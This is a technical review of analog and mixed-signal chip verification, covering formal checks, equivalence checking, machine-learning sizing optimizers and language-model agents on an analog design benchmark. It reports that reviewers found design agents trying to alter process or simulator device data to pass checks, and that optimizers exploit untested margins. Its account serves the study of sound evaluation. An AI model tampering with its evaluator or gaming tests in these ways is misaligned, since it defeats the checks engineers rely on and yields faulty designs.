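The block, which Infineon uses in chips for cars, stores values from other parts of the chip. Its analog part is a memory that allows one write and any number of reads. The digital part has a serial interface, which receives data one bit at a time, and a bank of registers. When the digital part requests a read or a write, the analog part responds with handshake signals that show whether it is busy or ready. This version was a test chip for a smaller analog circuit. Mohanty and Gadde note that engineers often check test chips only loosely and then have to pay for a respin.

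The properties are assertions about sequences of signals. A typical one is that after the interface writes a value to a register, a later read returns the same value. Others cover how data passes along a chain of devices and how the interface communicates with the analog part. Mohanty and Gadde generated these assertions automatically from a structured description of the registers. They also ran ready-made formal checks on register access and on the wiring between the analog and digital parts.

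### State explosion and k-induction

Some proofs did not finish at first. A read that follows a write needs another transaction in between, and the tool had to allow for that transaction being either a read or a write, which multiplied the number of states. Mohanty and Gadde dealt with this by using k-induction.

Ordinary induction shows that a property holds at the start, and that if it holds in one clock cycle, it also holds in the next. The second part can fail because of states the circuit never reaches. Suppose a controller alternates between states 0 and 1 and must never enter state 3. It also has an unused state 2, which can't be reached from any other state but would lead to state 3. The property holds in state 2 but not one cycle later, so ordinary induction fails even though the controller is safe.

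With k-induction, the tool checks the first k cycles, then assumes that the property has held for k cycles in a row and tries to prove that it holds in the next. For k = 2, a violation would need two permitted states followed by state 3. The second permitted state would have to be state 2, but no state leads to state 2, so the proof succeeds.

A helper assertion, such as "the controller is never in state 2", has the same effect. For the memory block, the tool pointed to a helper assertion that the register data stay stable, and the proof then finished quickly. Someone has to prove the helper assertion too, or it becomes another assumption.

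### Fitting the analog part into a digital tool

Mohanty and Gadde first assumed that the analog part behaves ideally. They then added a behavioral model of the part, which its developers had written only for simulation. Formal tools accept only code that synthesis software can turn into logic gates, so the model needed several changes.

A conversion package turned the analog signal types into digital ones, which let the tool read the model but not check whether any analog value was correct. The model's delays were replaced with flip-flops that hold a signal back for a whole number of clock cycles, an acknowledged approximation of the real timing. Some simulation-only constructs were also rewritten, and checking that the new model is equivalent to the old one was left to future work.

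The project took one working week and found four kinds of bugs. Some connections had mismatched widths. One register did not reset when a new transaction began, and some fields accepted writes even though the specification made them read-only. The interface also did not respond to an interrupted transfer, which corrupted both that transfer and the next one.

These are all faults in the digital logic or its connections. *Efficient Verification of a RADAR SoC Using Formal and Simulation-Based Methods* (Kumar, Litterick and Candido, 2024), also from Infineon, describes a similar division of work on a radar chip. The engineers used formal tools on digital blocks such as queues and arbiters, and simulated the digital logic with models that represent analog signals as real numbers. They had hoped to verify the chip's analog multiplexers formally too, but the tools could not read them.

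### From the model to the transistors

The proofs for the memory block show that the digital logic has the stated properties when connected to the rewritten model. This result applies to the chip only if the rewritten model matches the original model and the original matches the transistors, and Mohanty and Gadde checked neither match.

Suppose that in the handshake, the model's analog part always has its data ready four clock cycles after a request, and the digital logic reads the data then. If a slow, cold chip takes five cycles, the logic reads too early, even though it passed the proof. A more cautious model would allow the data to arrive anywhere from three to six cycles after the request. The tool would then reject this logic, and the analog engineers would only have to show that the real delay stays within that range.

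Hybrid automata extracted from netlists could replace handwritten models, but they also have to match the transistors' behavior. If a program generates both the circuit and its model, the same mistake could appear in both, as it could in a machine-written test bench.

### Tolerance and input range

Steinhorst points out in *Formal Verification Methodologies for Nonlinear Analog Circuits* (2011) that analog circuits can be equivalent only within a tolerance, so a checker needs both a measure of the difference between two circuits and a limit on it.

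Suppose a behavioral model multiplies its input by 10, while the transistor amplifier it represents gives an output of tanh(10u) volts for an input of u volts. The amplifier's output is nearly 10u volts when u is close to zero, but it saturates at ±1 V for larger inputs.

| Input | Model output | Amplifier output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mV | 100 mV | 99.7 mV | 0.3 mV |
| 17 mV | 170 mV | 168.4 mV | 1.6 mV |
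| 50 mV | 500 mV | 462 mV | 38 mV |
| 200 mV | 2,000 mV | 964 mV | 1,036 mV |

The outputs agree within 1 percent for inputs up to about 17 mV, but at an input of 200 mV the model's output is twice the amplifier's. Whether the two are equivalent depends on the tolerance and the input range. With a tolerance of 1 mV, they are equivalent for inputs within ±14 mV. The range widens to ±31 mV with a tolerance of 10 mV, and to ±71 mV with a tolerance of 100 mV. A complete claim of equivalence would need to include both the tolerance and the range, for example that the outputs differ by at most 10 mV for every input between −31 and +31 mV.

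Someone must then ensure that the rest of the chip keeps the input within this range. Lim (2012), in *Model Validation of Mixed-Signal Systems*, requires every model to specify a valid range for each input and adds assertions that report violations during simulation. Because manufacturing variation changes the valid range, Lim also trained a classifier to predict when a block would stop working. In one test on a phase-locked loop with a deliberately added fault, the classifier missed 20 of the 77 cases that failed.

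### Linear circuits and linear intent

A checker can use algebra to prove that a linear circuit is equivalent to its behavioral model. In *Equivalence Checking of System-Level and SPICE-Level Models of Linear Analog Filters*, Coşkun, Hassan and Drechsler turn a netlist into a graph of its equations and remove one variable at a time until only the transfer function from input to output is left. They then compare its coefficients with those in the behavioral model. A fifth-order low-pass filter required 12 removals. The result covers inputs of every size and shape, but only because ideal resistors, capacitors and inductors never saturate.

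Lim extends the idea to transistor circuits. Like the Rambus engineers, Lim relies on the fact that designers intend most analog circuits to be linear in some quantity. The checker applies the same test inputs to the netlist and the model, fits a matrix of gains to each set of results and compares the two matrices. A linear circuit with N analog inputs needs only N + 1 tests. Each control bit that switches the circuit to a different mode doubles the number of tests. The checker runs some extra tests to measure how well a linear fit describes the results.

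The method targets simple mistakes, such as an inverted signal or a bus connected in reverse order. According to Lim, chips fail from such mistakes because digital designers treat an analog model as the specification, while analog designers treat it as an approximation and may never check it against the circuit. In one example, a circuit that adjusts a clock signal had gains of −1.0 and −0.026 from its two inputs. A correct model had gains of −1.0 and −0.028, and a model with an inverted control input had −1.0 and +0.028. The wrong sign is obvious without a precise tolerance, so Lim doesn't set one and instead copies the netlist's gains into the model once the obvious errors are gone.

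Lim tried the checker on blocks of a 40-channel analog-to-digital converter. The model of one current source lacked an offset current and gave one output the wrong sign. The model of the input sampler left out an error of about 27 mV that occurs when the sampler's switch opens.

A comparison that combines the effects of several control bits can miss an error in one of them. Lim inverted the least significant of six control bits in one model, and the overall gain changed by only about 1 percent. Comparing each bit separately revealed the error, because the gain from that bit was 0.027 in the netlist and −0.027 in the model.

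The fitted gains would prove equivalence if both circuits were exactly linear. For real circuits, a good fit is evidence about the tested inputs but does not limit how much the circuits could differ at other inputs. In the tanh example, tests below 17 mV would fit a straight line very well.

### Comparing sampled states

Circuits with capacitors need a more general comparison, because their output depends on their present state as well as their input. In 1995, Hedrich and Barke introduced a method that compares two circuits state by state. This method later became the tool Vera.

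The two circuits are hard to compare because they usually have different variables. A netlist may have dozens of node voltages and its behavioral model only one or two. At each sampled state, the checker linearizes both circuits and calculates the eigenvalues, which describe how quickly deviations grow or die away. It drops the very fast ones, which mostly come from parasitics, and sorts the rest. This gives both circuits the same short list of state variables, z. The checker then compares how quickly z changes in each circuit, moves both circuits to a neighboring state and repeats the comparison.

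Steinhorst developed an alternative that generates an input signal designed to take a circuit through every sampled state. A simulator applies this signal to both circuits, and the checker compares their outputs. The next table gives the reported difference and run time for each method's comparison of a transistor netlist with a simpler model. The dimensions include inputs as well as state variables.

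| Circuit | Dimensions | Sampled states | Vera | Generated input signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-pass filter | 3 | 2,756 | 1.32%, 16.3 s | 11%, 48.1 s |
| Log-domain filter | 2 | 13,866 | 7.26%, 9.5 s | 5.73%, 19.6 s |
| Schmitt trigger | 2 | 754 | 3.51%, 5.5 s | 3.37%, 18.2 s |
| Transistor switch | 5 | 320 | 0.61%, 8.5 s | 0.88%, 14.3 s |
| Delta-sigma modulator | 8 | 21,001 | not applicable | 10.67%, 3 h 32 min |

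For the band-pass filter, the two methods give results that differ by a factor of eight for the same pair of circuits. Steinhorst attributes this to high-frequency behavior at the start of the simulation, which Vera captures less well. An output gate with a 5 percent limit would accept the model with one method and reject it with the other.

Vera could not compare the delta-sigma modulator with its model because their internal structures were too different. This is a serious limitation, since behavioral models are useful precisely because they are much simpler than the circuit. The generated signal worked, but 21,001 states spread evenly over eight dimensions give fewer than four values per dimension.

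Steinhorst calls the approach formal because the samples cover the whole reachable state space. However, the checker compares the circuits only at the sampled states or along one simulated path, so it could miss a larger difference between samples. To prove a bound on the difference, it would also need a limit on how much the difference can change from one sample to the next.

### Searching for the largest difference

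The number of points in a grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Coşkun, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Equivalence Checking of Nonlinear Analog Circuits using Gradient Ascent*, avoid the grid by moving step by step toward states where the circuits differ more. If ż_A and ż_B are the rates of change of the shared variables in the two circuits, the method looks for the largest value of ‖ż_A − ż_B‖². The gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase, is

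2(Λ_A − Λ_B)(ż_A − ż_B),

where Λ_A and Λ_B are diagonal matrices of the eigenvalues. The checker already has all of these quantities from its linear approximations. After each step it makes new approximations and calculates a new gradient. To avoid states that the circuit can't reach, each step outside the set of starting states must stay within a chosen angle, 30 degrees in the experiments, of the direction in which the circuit would move by itself.

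The search can stop at a local maximum, so it runs from several starting points. In the tanh example, a similar search over the input voltage would stay at 0 V if it started there, because the outputs are equal and the gradient is zero.

Coşkun and colleagues measured how the run time grows, using a low-pass filter built from repeated idealized stages:

| Dimensions | Vera | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|
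| 2 | 2.4 s | 0.6 s |
| 4 | 2,014 s | 4.3 s |
| 6 | out of memory | 51 s |
| 8 | out of memory | 880 s |
| 10 | out of memory | 23,400 s |

The reported 468-fold speed-up comes from the four-dimensional case. Speed-ups were smaller on more realistic circuits, at 16- to 47-fold for a pair of band-pass filters and 5.9-fold for a ten-transistor amplifier.

The amplifier's behavioral model used a tanh function, and the search found a difference of about 26 percent between the model and the netlist. At the worst point, the output current was 27 µA in the netlist and 79 µA in the model, almost three times as much. The percentage is low because the error measure divides by twice the largest rate of change found in either circuit. A tolerance therefore means little unless the claim also defines the error measure.

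Vera reported 32 percent for the same amplifier, and Coşkun and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to different ways of excluding unreachable states. The gradient method searches for a counterexample and does not prove a bound. Finding a large difference in a reachable state shows that the model is wrong, but finding only small differences does not rule out a larger one elsewhere.

### Finding defects that a test cannot detect

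In 2024, a team including Hedrich, Abel and engineers from Infineon applied the sampled-state method to an industrial problem in *Identifying Undetectable Defects Using Equivalence Checking*. Makers of safety-critical chips aim to ship no defective parts, so they simulate many possible manufacturing defects, such as short circuits and broken connections, to check whether their tests would catch them. Some defects barely affect the output, and engineers can waste a lot of time looking for a test that reveals them.

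The checker compares the intact circuit with a copy that contains one defect. It measures the difference by squaring the output error and adding it up over time, because a tester can't register a very short spike. If the largest value is below the tester's threshold, the checker marks the defect as undetectable. Otherwise it generates an input signal that should reveal the defect, and a simulation tests whether it does. If the simulation doesn't confirm the difference, or if the checker fails, the defect remains undecided.

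| Circuit | Transistors | Defects | Undetectable | Undecided | Processor time for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter | 8 | 52 | 4 (8%) | 0 | 35 s |
| Voltage reference | 44 | 438 | 88 (20%) | 100 | 23 h |
| Switched-capacitor filter | 51 | 361 | 70 (19%) | 105 | 61 h |
| Chopper amplifier | 125 | 882 | 167 (19%) | 222 | 88 h |

For the chopper amplifier, the standard test signal detected 358 defects, or 41 percent. The generated signals detected another 135. Counting these and excluding the undetectable defects raises the coverage to 69 percent. The gain is useful in practice, even though a quarter of the defects remain undecided.

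The task suits the method because the two netlists differ by only one defect, so their internal structures are almost the same. A behavioral model and a transistor netlist are much harder to match. The results also depend on the threshold, since a less sensitive tester makes more defects undetectable.

Hedrich and colleagues describe some defects as proven undetectable, but this conclusion rests on sampled states and on simplified equations that reduce up to 45 variables to two or three. A full simulation confirms any difference the checker reports, but not a finding that two circuits are equivalent. An output gate would have to rely on that unconfirmed finding to accept a design.

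## Transistor sizes chosen by machine-learning optimizers

A newly sized analog circuit usually has no reference design to compare with, so engineers check it by simulating it at a set of process, voltage and temperature (PVT) corners. The sizing program normally uses the same simulations to guide its search, so it may produce a design that passes at the tested corners but fails between them.

### Sizing as a search

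The circuit's topology is fixed, and the program chooses a sizing, which is a set of transistor dimensions, resistances and capacitances. Simulation computes measurements such as gain and power from a given sizing. *LOADBench* (2026) describes the sizing task as the inverse problem, finding values that give the desired measurements. There are far too many possible sizings to try them all. One amplifier in *PVTSizing 2.0* has 20 adjustable values and about 2 × 10⁵⁰ possible sizings.

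The search needs a score that shows how close a failing design is to passing. PVTSizing 2.0 compares each measurement F with its limit C. If the limit is a minimum and both numbers are positive, the relative margin is

h = (F − C)/(F + C).

Each margin is the difference between the achieved and required values divided by their sum, with the sign reversed if the specification sets a maximum. The score is the sum of the negative margins. If an amplifier needs a gain of at least 70 dB and has 60 dB, its margin is −10/130, or −0.08. If it may use 1 mW and uses 1.5 mW, the margin is −0.5/2.5, or −0.20. The score is then −0.28, however comfortably the amplifier meets its other specifications. Every design that meets all its specifications instead scores 0.2, whether it meets them barely or easily.

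Bayesian optimization starts from a few simulated sizings and fits a statistical model that predicts the score of any other sizing, along with an uncertainty. Suppose the model predicts −0.10 for sizing A, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and −0.20 for sizing B, with a standard deviation of 0.09. A common rule adds two standard deviations to each prediction, which gives −0.06 for A and −0.02 for B. The program therefore simulates B, which could turn out much better than predicted. If B scores badly, the updated model predicts lower scores near B with less uncertainty, and the next round may choose A.

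In reinforcement learning, a neural network learns which changes to make. *AutoCkt* (Settaluri, Haj-Ali and colleagues, 2020) gives each parameter a grid of allowed values and starts it in the middle. The network receives the latest measurements, the target specification and the current sizes. It moves each parameter one step up or down, or leaves it unchanged. A simulator measures the new circuit, and the program calculates a reward from the missed specifications, with a bonus for meeting the target. For a two-stage amplifier, this repeats up to 30 times. After many such runs, training adjusts the network to make well-rewarded moves more likely.

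The trained network met 963 of 1,000 new targets for this amplifier, using an average of 27 simulations per target, while a genetic algorithm needed 1,063. Training took roughly 10,000 simulations, so after about ten targets the network had used fewer simulations in total than the genetic algorithm would have.

### From one condition to thousands

Most of AutoCkt's tests used a single set of operating conditions, and only an experiment that included layout parasitics took the worst result across process, voltage and temperature (PVT) variations. *Simulation-Efficient Analog Circuit Yield Optimization via Monte Carlo Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimation* (2026) lists several successors that made variation part of the search. *RobustAnalog* (2022) treats each corner, or combination of PVT conditions, as a separate learning task and skips redundant ones. The original PVTSizing (2024) added Bayesian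 optimization to find good starting designs.

*GLOVA* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for mismatch. In each round, its program simulates a few random mismatch samples at the worst corner. Several neural networks then predict how bad the worst case could be, and the program uses a pessimistic combination of their predictions. The next table shows how often three programs successfully sized part of a memory chip under increasingly strict tests.

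| Test | Simulations per full test | GLOVA | PVTSizing | RobustAnalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 corners | 30 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 corners, 100 mismatch samples each | 3,000 | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| 6 voltage and temperature settings, 1,000 process and mismatch samples each | 6,000 | 100% | 87% | 53% |

GLOVA needed 390 simulations in total to find a design that passed the corner test, and 72,853 to find one that passed the strictest test. Passing the corner test is therefore a poor predictor of passing under mismatch.

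### PVTSizing 2.0

The 2026 version of PVTSizing goes back to testing corners only, with 45 conditions for most circuits. One neural network, the "critic", predicts a design's score at each corner, and another, the "actor", proposes designs for which the critic should predict high scores. Bayesian optimization adds up to four candidates near designs that the program has already simulated. The program picks the candidate for which the critic predicts improvement at the largest number of failing corners. Conventional software rounds the sizes to permitted values, runs the simulator and calculates the scores.

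To save time, the program simulates only the typical corner, the corners that currently fail and a few others in each round. It keeps one result per corner, and these results can come from different designs, so every corner may have a passing result even though no single design passes at every corner. The program therefore tests a design under all the conditions before accepting it.

Each method had ten runs on each of four circuits, with a limit of ten hours per run:

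| Method | Successful runs | Mean simulations | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five optimizers in a commercial tool | 23 of 40 | 10,380 | 2.9 h |
| RobustAnalog | 37 of 40 | 6,561 | 2.2 h |
| Original PVTSizing | 38 of 40 | 1,509 | 4.0 h |
| PVTSizing 2.0 | 40 of 40 | 1,531 | 0.5 h |

The mean simulation counts include only successful runs, so they understate how many simulations are needed by methods that fail on hard cases. Still, PVTSizing 2.0 needed few simulations. It averaged 1,052 for the amplifier with 20 adjustable values, about the number needed to test 23 designs at all 45 conditions.

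Language models have a minor role in PVTSizing 2.0. An agent prepares the task and reports the results, while a second, optional model suggests which parameters to change together. The optimizer determines how far to change them. On an amplifier with 42 adjustable values, suggestions from GPT-6 Astra cut the mean number of simulations from 2,964 to 1,914, but suggestions from the older GPT-5.5 made almost no difference.

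### AnalogScout

The language-model agent in *AnalogScout* does more of the design work. It edits the netlist and sets targets for parts of the circuit, and a solver then calculates the transistor sizes from lookup tables. For example, the agent might require a transconductance (the change in current per volt at the gate) of at least 0.2 mA/V and a ratio of transconductance to current between 16 and 20 per volt. The solver uses 20 to save power, so the transistor needs a current of 0.2/20 mA, or 10 µA. If the table gives 0.5 µA per micrometer of width at that ratio, the transistor must be 20 µm wide. This takes at most three quick simulations for each part of the circuit.

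An evaluator that the agent can't change then checks whether the design passes. This precaution is sensible because reviewers of *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), a test of design agents, found attempts to alter the temperature coefficients in the process design kit. AnalogScout's evaluator checks the typical corner, then four combinations of process and supply voltage at each of two temperatures, −40 °C and 125 °C. A design must meet every specification at all nine corners.

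The aim is to minimize power using at most 16,000 simulations, where each test bench at each corner counts as one. The next table compares the median results with those of CMA-ES, an evolutionary optimizer with the same limit.

| Amplifier | Power limit | Starting design | CMA-ES | AnalogScout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 600 µW | 451 µW | 124 µW | 61 µW |
| Folded-cascode | 550 µW | 414 µW | 163 µW | 98 µW |
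| Three-stage | 3,300 µW | 2,809 µW | 1,561 µW | 944 µW |

AnalogScout matched the final CMA-ES result after using about 7 percent of the budget. Much of the benefit came from starting most runs from one of the three best designs so far, which cut power by 18 percent compared with fresh starts. The lookup tables reduced the number of simulations, but they did not lower power significantly compared with restarting the agent from the same designs.

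### A fast model rechecked in SPICE

A search can also rely mostly on an approximate model and use SPICE to decide whether to accept a result. *NEMESIS2.0* (Ghosh, Harjani and Sapatnekar, 2026) uses a language model to derive an equation for each performance measure of a circuit. Software compares the equations with SPICE results at three representative sizings, and the language model revises any equation with an error above 5 percent. SPICE still calculates the resting point of each candidate, but the equations replace the slower simulations, which raises the speed from 0.14 to about 400 candidates per second.

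SPICE rechecks the final design against the original specifications, so nobody has to trust the equations. In 583 of 700 sizing tasks, the first design passed this check. In the others, the program tightened the targets that the design had missed and searched again, and all of them passed within five attempts.

A two-stage amplifier needed a bandwidth of at least 600 MHz. The first design met this requirement according to the equations, but reached only 220 MHz in SPICE. The program then raised the target to 700 MHz, and the second design reached 384 MHz in SPICE. With a target of 720 MHz, the third design reached 638 MHz and met the original requirement.

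The equation for this bandwidth had an average error of only 0.21 MHz on 1,000 random sizings of the same circuit, though most of these were probably much slower designs. On the first optimized design, the error was at least 380 MHz. A search for high predicted bandwidth tends to find designs for which the prediction is too high, so accuracy on random designs is a poor guide to accuracy on the chosen one. SPICE simulation revealed the error here, but an optimizer that searches directly in SPICE can similarly find designs that score well only because of gaps in the SPICE tests.

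### A failure between two temperatures

A bandgap voltage reference supplies a nearly constant voltage of about 1.2 V. It adds a voltage that falls with temperature to one that rises. They don't cancel perfectly, so the output follows a shallow curve, often with a peak in the middle of the temperature range:

V = V_peak − a(T − T_peak)².

Suppose a bandgap reference's output voltage peaks at 42.5 °C, halfway between −40 and 125 °C, and falls by 0.8 µV times the square of the number of degrees from the peak. Both ends of the range are 82.5 °C from the peak, so the output there is 0.8 × 82.5² µV, or 5.4 mV, below its maximum. PVTSizing 2.0 includes a bandgap reference whose output may vary by at most 25 parts per million per °C. For a 1.2 V output, that allows 4.95 mV over the 165 °C range, so the example circuit fails. A test at only −40 and 125 °C would show no variation, because the output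 is the same at both temperatures.

Adding a test at 27 °C reveals a variation of 5.25 mV, which is enough to reject the circuit, but this test would not catch every such fault. With a = 0.75 µV/°C², for example, the circuit passes because the three tests show a variation of only 4.92 mV, although the true variation is 5.10 mV.

PVTSizing 2.0 avoids the problem by sweeping the temperature from −40 to 125 °C at each of 15 combinations of process and supply voltage. If the steps were 5 °C, at least one tested temperature would be within 2.5 °C of the peak, and the sweep would underestimate the variation by at most 0.8 × 2.5², or 5 µV. This bound depends on knowing that the curve is no sharper than assumed.

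AnalogScout sizes amplifiers, which can also perform worst in the middle of the temperature range. Its evaluator tests eight of the nine corners only at the two extreme temperatures, so it could miss such a fault, for example in a slow chip at room temperature.

### Whether optimizers are more likely to end in a blind spot

The bandgap example suggests why an optimizer might be especially prone to such failures. The two-temperature test does not measure curvature, so an optimizer that minimizes power will let the curvature increase if that saves power. A human designer who knows how bandgap references work would expect the curve and sweep the temperature.

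Trying more designs raises the risk of choosing a faulty one only when the fault tends to improve the quantity being optimized. Suppose 1 percent of the designs that pass a test have a hidden fault. A designer who accepts the first passing design has a 1 percent chance of choosing a faulty one. If an optimizer finds 300 independent passing designs and keeps the one with the lowest power, the chance is still 1 percent if the fault has no effect on power. But if every faulty design uses less power than every sound one, the optimizer will choose a faulty design whenever at least one of the 300 is faulty, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

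Many real faults improve a design's score. According to *SLIC* (2026), which trains small language models to size amplifiers, simple scoring can favor circuits that use little power because they don't amplify. SLIC therefore gives no credit for low power unless a circuit has positive gain, and it gives passing designs a bonus for extra margin.

*SABLE* describes an amplifier designed by Claude Opus 4.8 that had a worst-case gain of 51.8 dB and a bandwidth of 695 MHz, both well above the required minimums. Its phase margin was −7 degrees, so it would have oscillated. The benchmark rejected it only because its developers had added a phase-margin requirement. *SABLE* presents a second design, from GPT-5.4 mini, as another example of this, but that design's listed gain of 41 dB is below the 45 dB minimum, so it would have failed anyway.

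Older experiments on physical circuits show the same effect. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts how Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a reprogrammable chip to distinguish two frequencies. The resulting circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperatures and relied on peculiarities of that particular chip. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 more recent anecdotes from machine learning, many of them about programs that met a task's literal requirements but not its purpose. People collect such stories because they are surprising, so the collections show that the problem occurs but not how often.

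Human engineers also design circuits with faults that simulation misses, including the ring oscillators and phase-locked loops that failed in practice. They can be worse than optimizers at meeting the limits that are tested. In *AgenticSizing* (2026), a manually designed bandgap reference used 1.051 µW, exceeding its 1 µW limit, while an evolutionary optimizer met every specification in all five attempts. But this comparison covers only the specified measurements, not untested conditions.

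*AIChilles* (2026) offers a more relevant comparison, although it examines software: AI-evolved programs that assign models to graphics processors. Some of the programs' rules suited the small set of benchmark workloads but were not part of the original objective. The original human-written program was less aggressive and more robust.

None of these studies compared human and optimizer designs for the same analog specifications under conditions outside the original tests. An optimizer seems more likely to produce a fault that the tests miss when the fault improves its score, but nobody has measured how much more likely. The difference probably depends on the objective. Minimizing power favors designs that use up every margin the tests don't protect, while an objective that rewards margin favors them less.

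### Conditions withheld from the search

One countermeasure is to test the finished design under conditions that the optimizer never used. At sign-off, *AnalogScout* uses separate scripts to measure the design again and check that every transistor stays in saturation, its normal operating region, with a 50 mV margin at all nine corners. During the search, the evaluator checks saturation only at the typical corner. The best designs also undergo the 500-sample mismatch test described earlier, which the search doesn't use.

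Of 156 designs from all the methods compared, 46 failed the new measurements. Forty of these failed only the 50 mV margin, which the search had not checked at every corner. The other six missed a specification by at most 0.5 percent, so they had almost no margin even on measurements the search had used. For example, the best three-stage amplifier missed its 170-nanosecond settling-time specification by 0.15 percent at one corner.

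These failures are consistent with the idea that optimizers use up untested margins, but harder optimization did not clearly make them more common. AnalogScout achieved much lower power than CMA-ES, but their failure rates were similar, with 29 of 111 AnalogScout designs and 3 of 12 CMA-ES designs failing. The CMA-ES sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference.

Test conditions withheld from the optimizer provide an independent check only if their results stay out of the search. When a design fails PVTSizing 2.0's full test, the program adds the measurements to its training data and continues searching, so the test's 45 conditions are part of the search. AnalogScout's developers plan to check saturation at all corners during the search. That should produce better designs, but the same check at sign-off would no longer be independent, and they would need new withheld conditions to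 find other faults.

Random test conditions are harder to design around than fixed ones. In the first bandgap example, the output is more than 4.95 mV above its value at the ends for temperatures between about 18 and 67 °C, which is 30 percent of the range. Comparing the output at one random temperature with its value at the ends would therefore reveal the fault 30 percent of the time, and testing ten random temperatures would reveal it 97 percent of the time. A fault confined to one degree would probably escape all ten. GLOVA similarly draws new mismatch samples each time it tests a design, so its optimizer can't tailor a circuit to a particular set as it could to a fixed list of corners.

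## Language-model agents on fifty analog design tasks

A sizing optimizer works on a given topology, whereas a language model can propose the topology too. Some early systems used models trained specifically on circuits, which had to be written as sequences of symbols. *AaLLM* (Habib, Hart and Fayazi, 2026) describes two of them. LaMAGIC (2024) generated power converters, in some versions as a matrix showing which components connect to which. AnalogGenie (2025) wrote each circuit as a walk that follows every connection once. *SAFTAC* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that AnalogGenie's training data contained thousands of circuits but no target specifications, so it learned to produce new topologies but not to aim for a particular gain or bandwidth.

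AnalogCoder (2025) instead used general-purpose language models without further training. The model wrote Python code describing a circuit. Software then ran the code, simulated the circuit, and returned any errors so the model could try again. The 24 test circuits used simple transistor models. Later agents run the simulator themselves, for hours at a time, with a factory's full device models.

### Fifty tasks from chip designers

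*Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench*, published in September 2026, tests language-model agents on analog design. More than 20 chip designers proposed over 100 problems. Reviewers checked the specifications and looked for shortcuts, and trial runs with six agents removed problems that were too easy. This left 50 tasks from 17 designers, ranging from a five-transistor amplifier to a 6-bit analog-to-digital converter that takes 100 million samples per second. Each task has a verified reference result, so at least one solution exists.

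An agent receives the specification, the required connections, starter files and a few example test benches. It chooses a topology and component sizes, writes its own test benches, simulates the circuit in ngspice and revises it. The transistors come from SKY130, an open process design kit from the chip manufacturer SkyWater.

Fifteen configurations each made three attempts at every task with a two-hour limit, for a total of 2,250 attempts. Each configuration combined a language model, a setting for how much the model reasons, and a harness, which is the software that lets the model edit files and run programs.

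### The isolated verifier

The benchmark checks each design with a verifier that runs in a separate environment and receives only the finished circuit. The agent receives every requirement but can't see the test benches that check them, and the verifier returns no results during an attempt. The developers isolated the verifier further after reviewers found agents trying to alter the simulator's device data.

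The verifier first checks that the netlist has the right connections, uses only permitted components and contains no forbidden idealized parts. It then simulates the circuit, which must pass every electrical check. The circuit also fails if a simulation doesn't finish or a measurement is missing, because otherwise crashing the simulator would let a circuit skip a check.

One check is one requirement at one operating condition, and the tasks have between 11 and 2,083 checks each. The largest number belongs to a 5-bit digital-to-analog converter, which turns the numbers 0 to 31 into 32 evenly spaced voltages. Three kinds of check make up most of the total:

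- **Position.** Each of the 32 voltages must lie within a quarter of a step of its ideal value.
- **Step size.** Each of the 31 steps between neighboring voltages must be within a quarter of a step of the ideal size.
- **Direction.** Each of the 31 steps must go upward.

The verifier makes these 94 checks at 11 combinations of process, voltage and temperature and for eight random samples of mismatch. At each of the 11 combinations, it makes another 27 checks. Two concern the ends of the range, one concerns power and six concern output resistance. The remaining 18 cover six changes of input at which several bits switch together, such as the change from 15 (01111 in binary) to 16 (10000), with three checks for each. The total is

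(11 + 8)(32 + 31 + 31) + 11(2 + 1 + 18 + 6) = 2,083.

The total of 2,083 checks overstates how much the verifier tests. If every step is within a quarter of its ideal size, it goes up by at least three-quarters of an ideal step, so a converter that passes the step-size checks also passes the direction checks. The 589 direction checks are therefore redundant. The paper acknowledges that checks can be correlated.

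For slowly changing inputs, the verifier covers all 32 possible values, as an exhaustive digital test would. It tests six of the 992 possible fast changes from one value to another. It also samples only a few points from the continuous ranges of temperature, supply voltage and mismatch.

The mismatch test is particularly weak. A converter design that fails on 10 percent of chips would pass all eight random samples 43 percent of the time. The verifier also runs these samples in addition to the 11 process, voltage and temperature combinations rather than repeating them at each one, so it doesn't test most combinations of mismatch with an extreme temperature or supply voltage.

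The random-number generator that produces the samples starts from the same values, or seeds, each time, so a given circuit always gets the same verdict. This makes the results reproducible, but running the test again provides no new evidence. An agent can't tune its design to the eight samples during an attempt because it never sees the results. The developers are releasing the verifier, which might let future agents tune their designs to the samples, so they plan to add new hidden tests to later versions.

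### Results

The share of attempts that passed every check ranged from 8.0 to 78.0 percent. The next table shows eight of the 15 configurations.

| Model | Attempts passed | Tasks solved at least once | Mean cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.0% | 45 of 50 | $31.56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.3% | 45 of 50 | $22.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.0% | 48 of 50 | $14.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.7% | 43 of 50 | $11.92 |
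| Kimi K3 | 49.3% | 34 of 50 | $5.52 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.0% | 31 of 50 | $0.37 |
| GLM-5.2 | 8.0% | 9 of 50 | $1.57 |
| MiMo 2.5 Pro | 8.0% | 8 of 50 | $2.66 |

The verifier rejected only 24 of the 2,250 submitted netlists (1.1 percent) as illegal. Of the 1,388 attempts that failed, 1,364 (98.3 percent) failed at the electrical stage. Some of these circuits could not be simulated or did the wrong job, while others worked but missed a limit.

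Models that did well on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, generally did well on the analog tasks too. But six models with DeepSWE scores between 67 and 70 passed from 31 to 78 percent of their analog attempts.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved more tasks at least once than Claude Fable 5, but solved only 18 in all three attempts, compared with 32 for Fable. A user can repeat a task until a design passes, but this takes time and money, and if the check is imperfect, it also raises the chance of accepting a faulty design.

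Extending the time limit from two to six hours raised the pass rates of five configurations by 14 to 20 percentage points. Extra time helped only when the model also reasoned a lot. In a smaller experiment with one attempt per task, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 72 to 82 percent at its highest reasoning setting but gained nothing at the three lowest.

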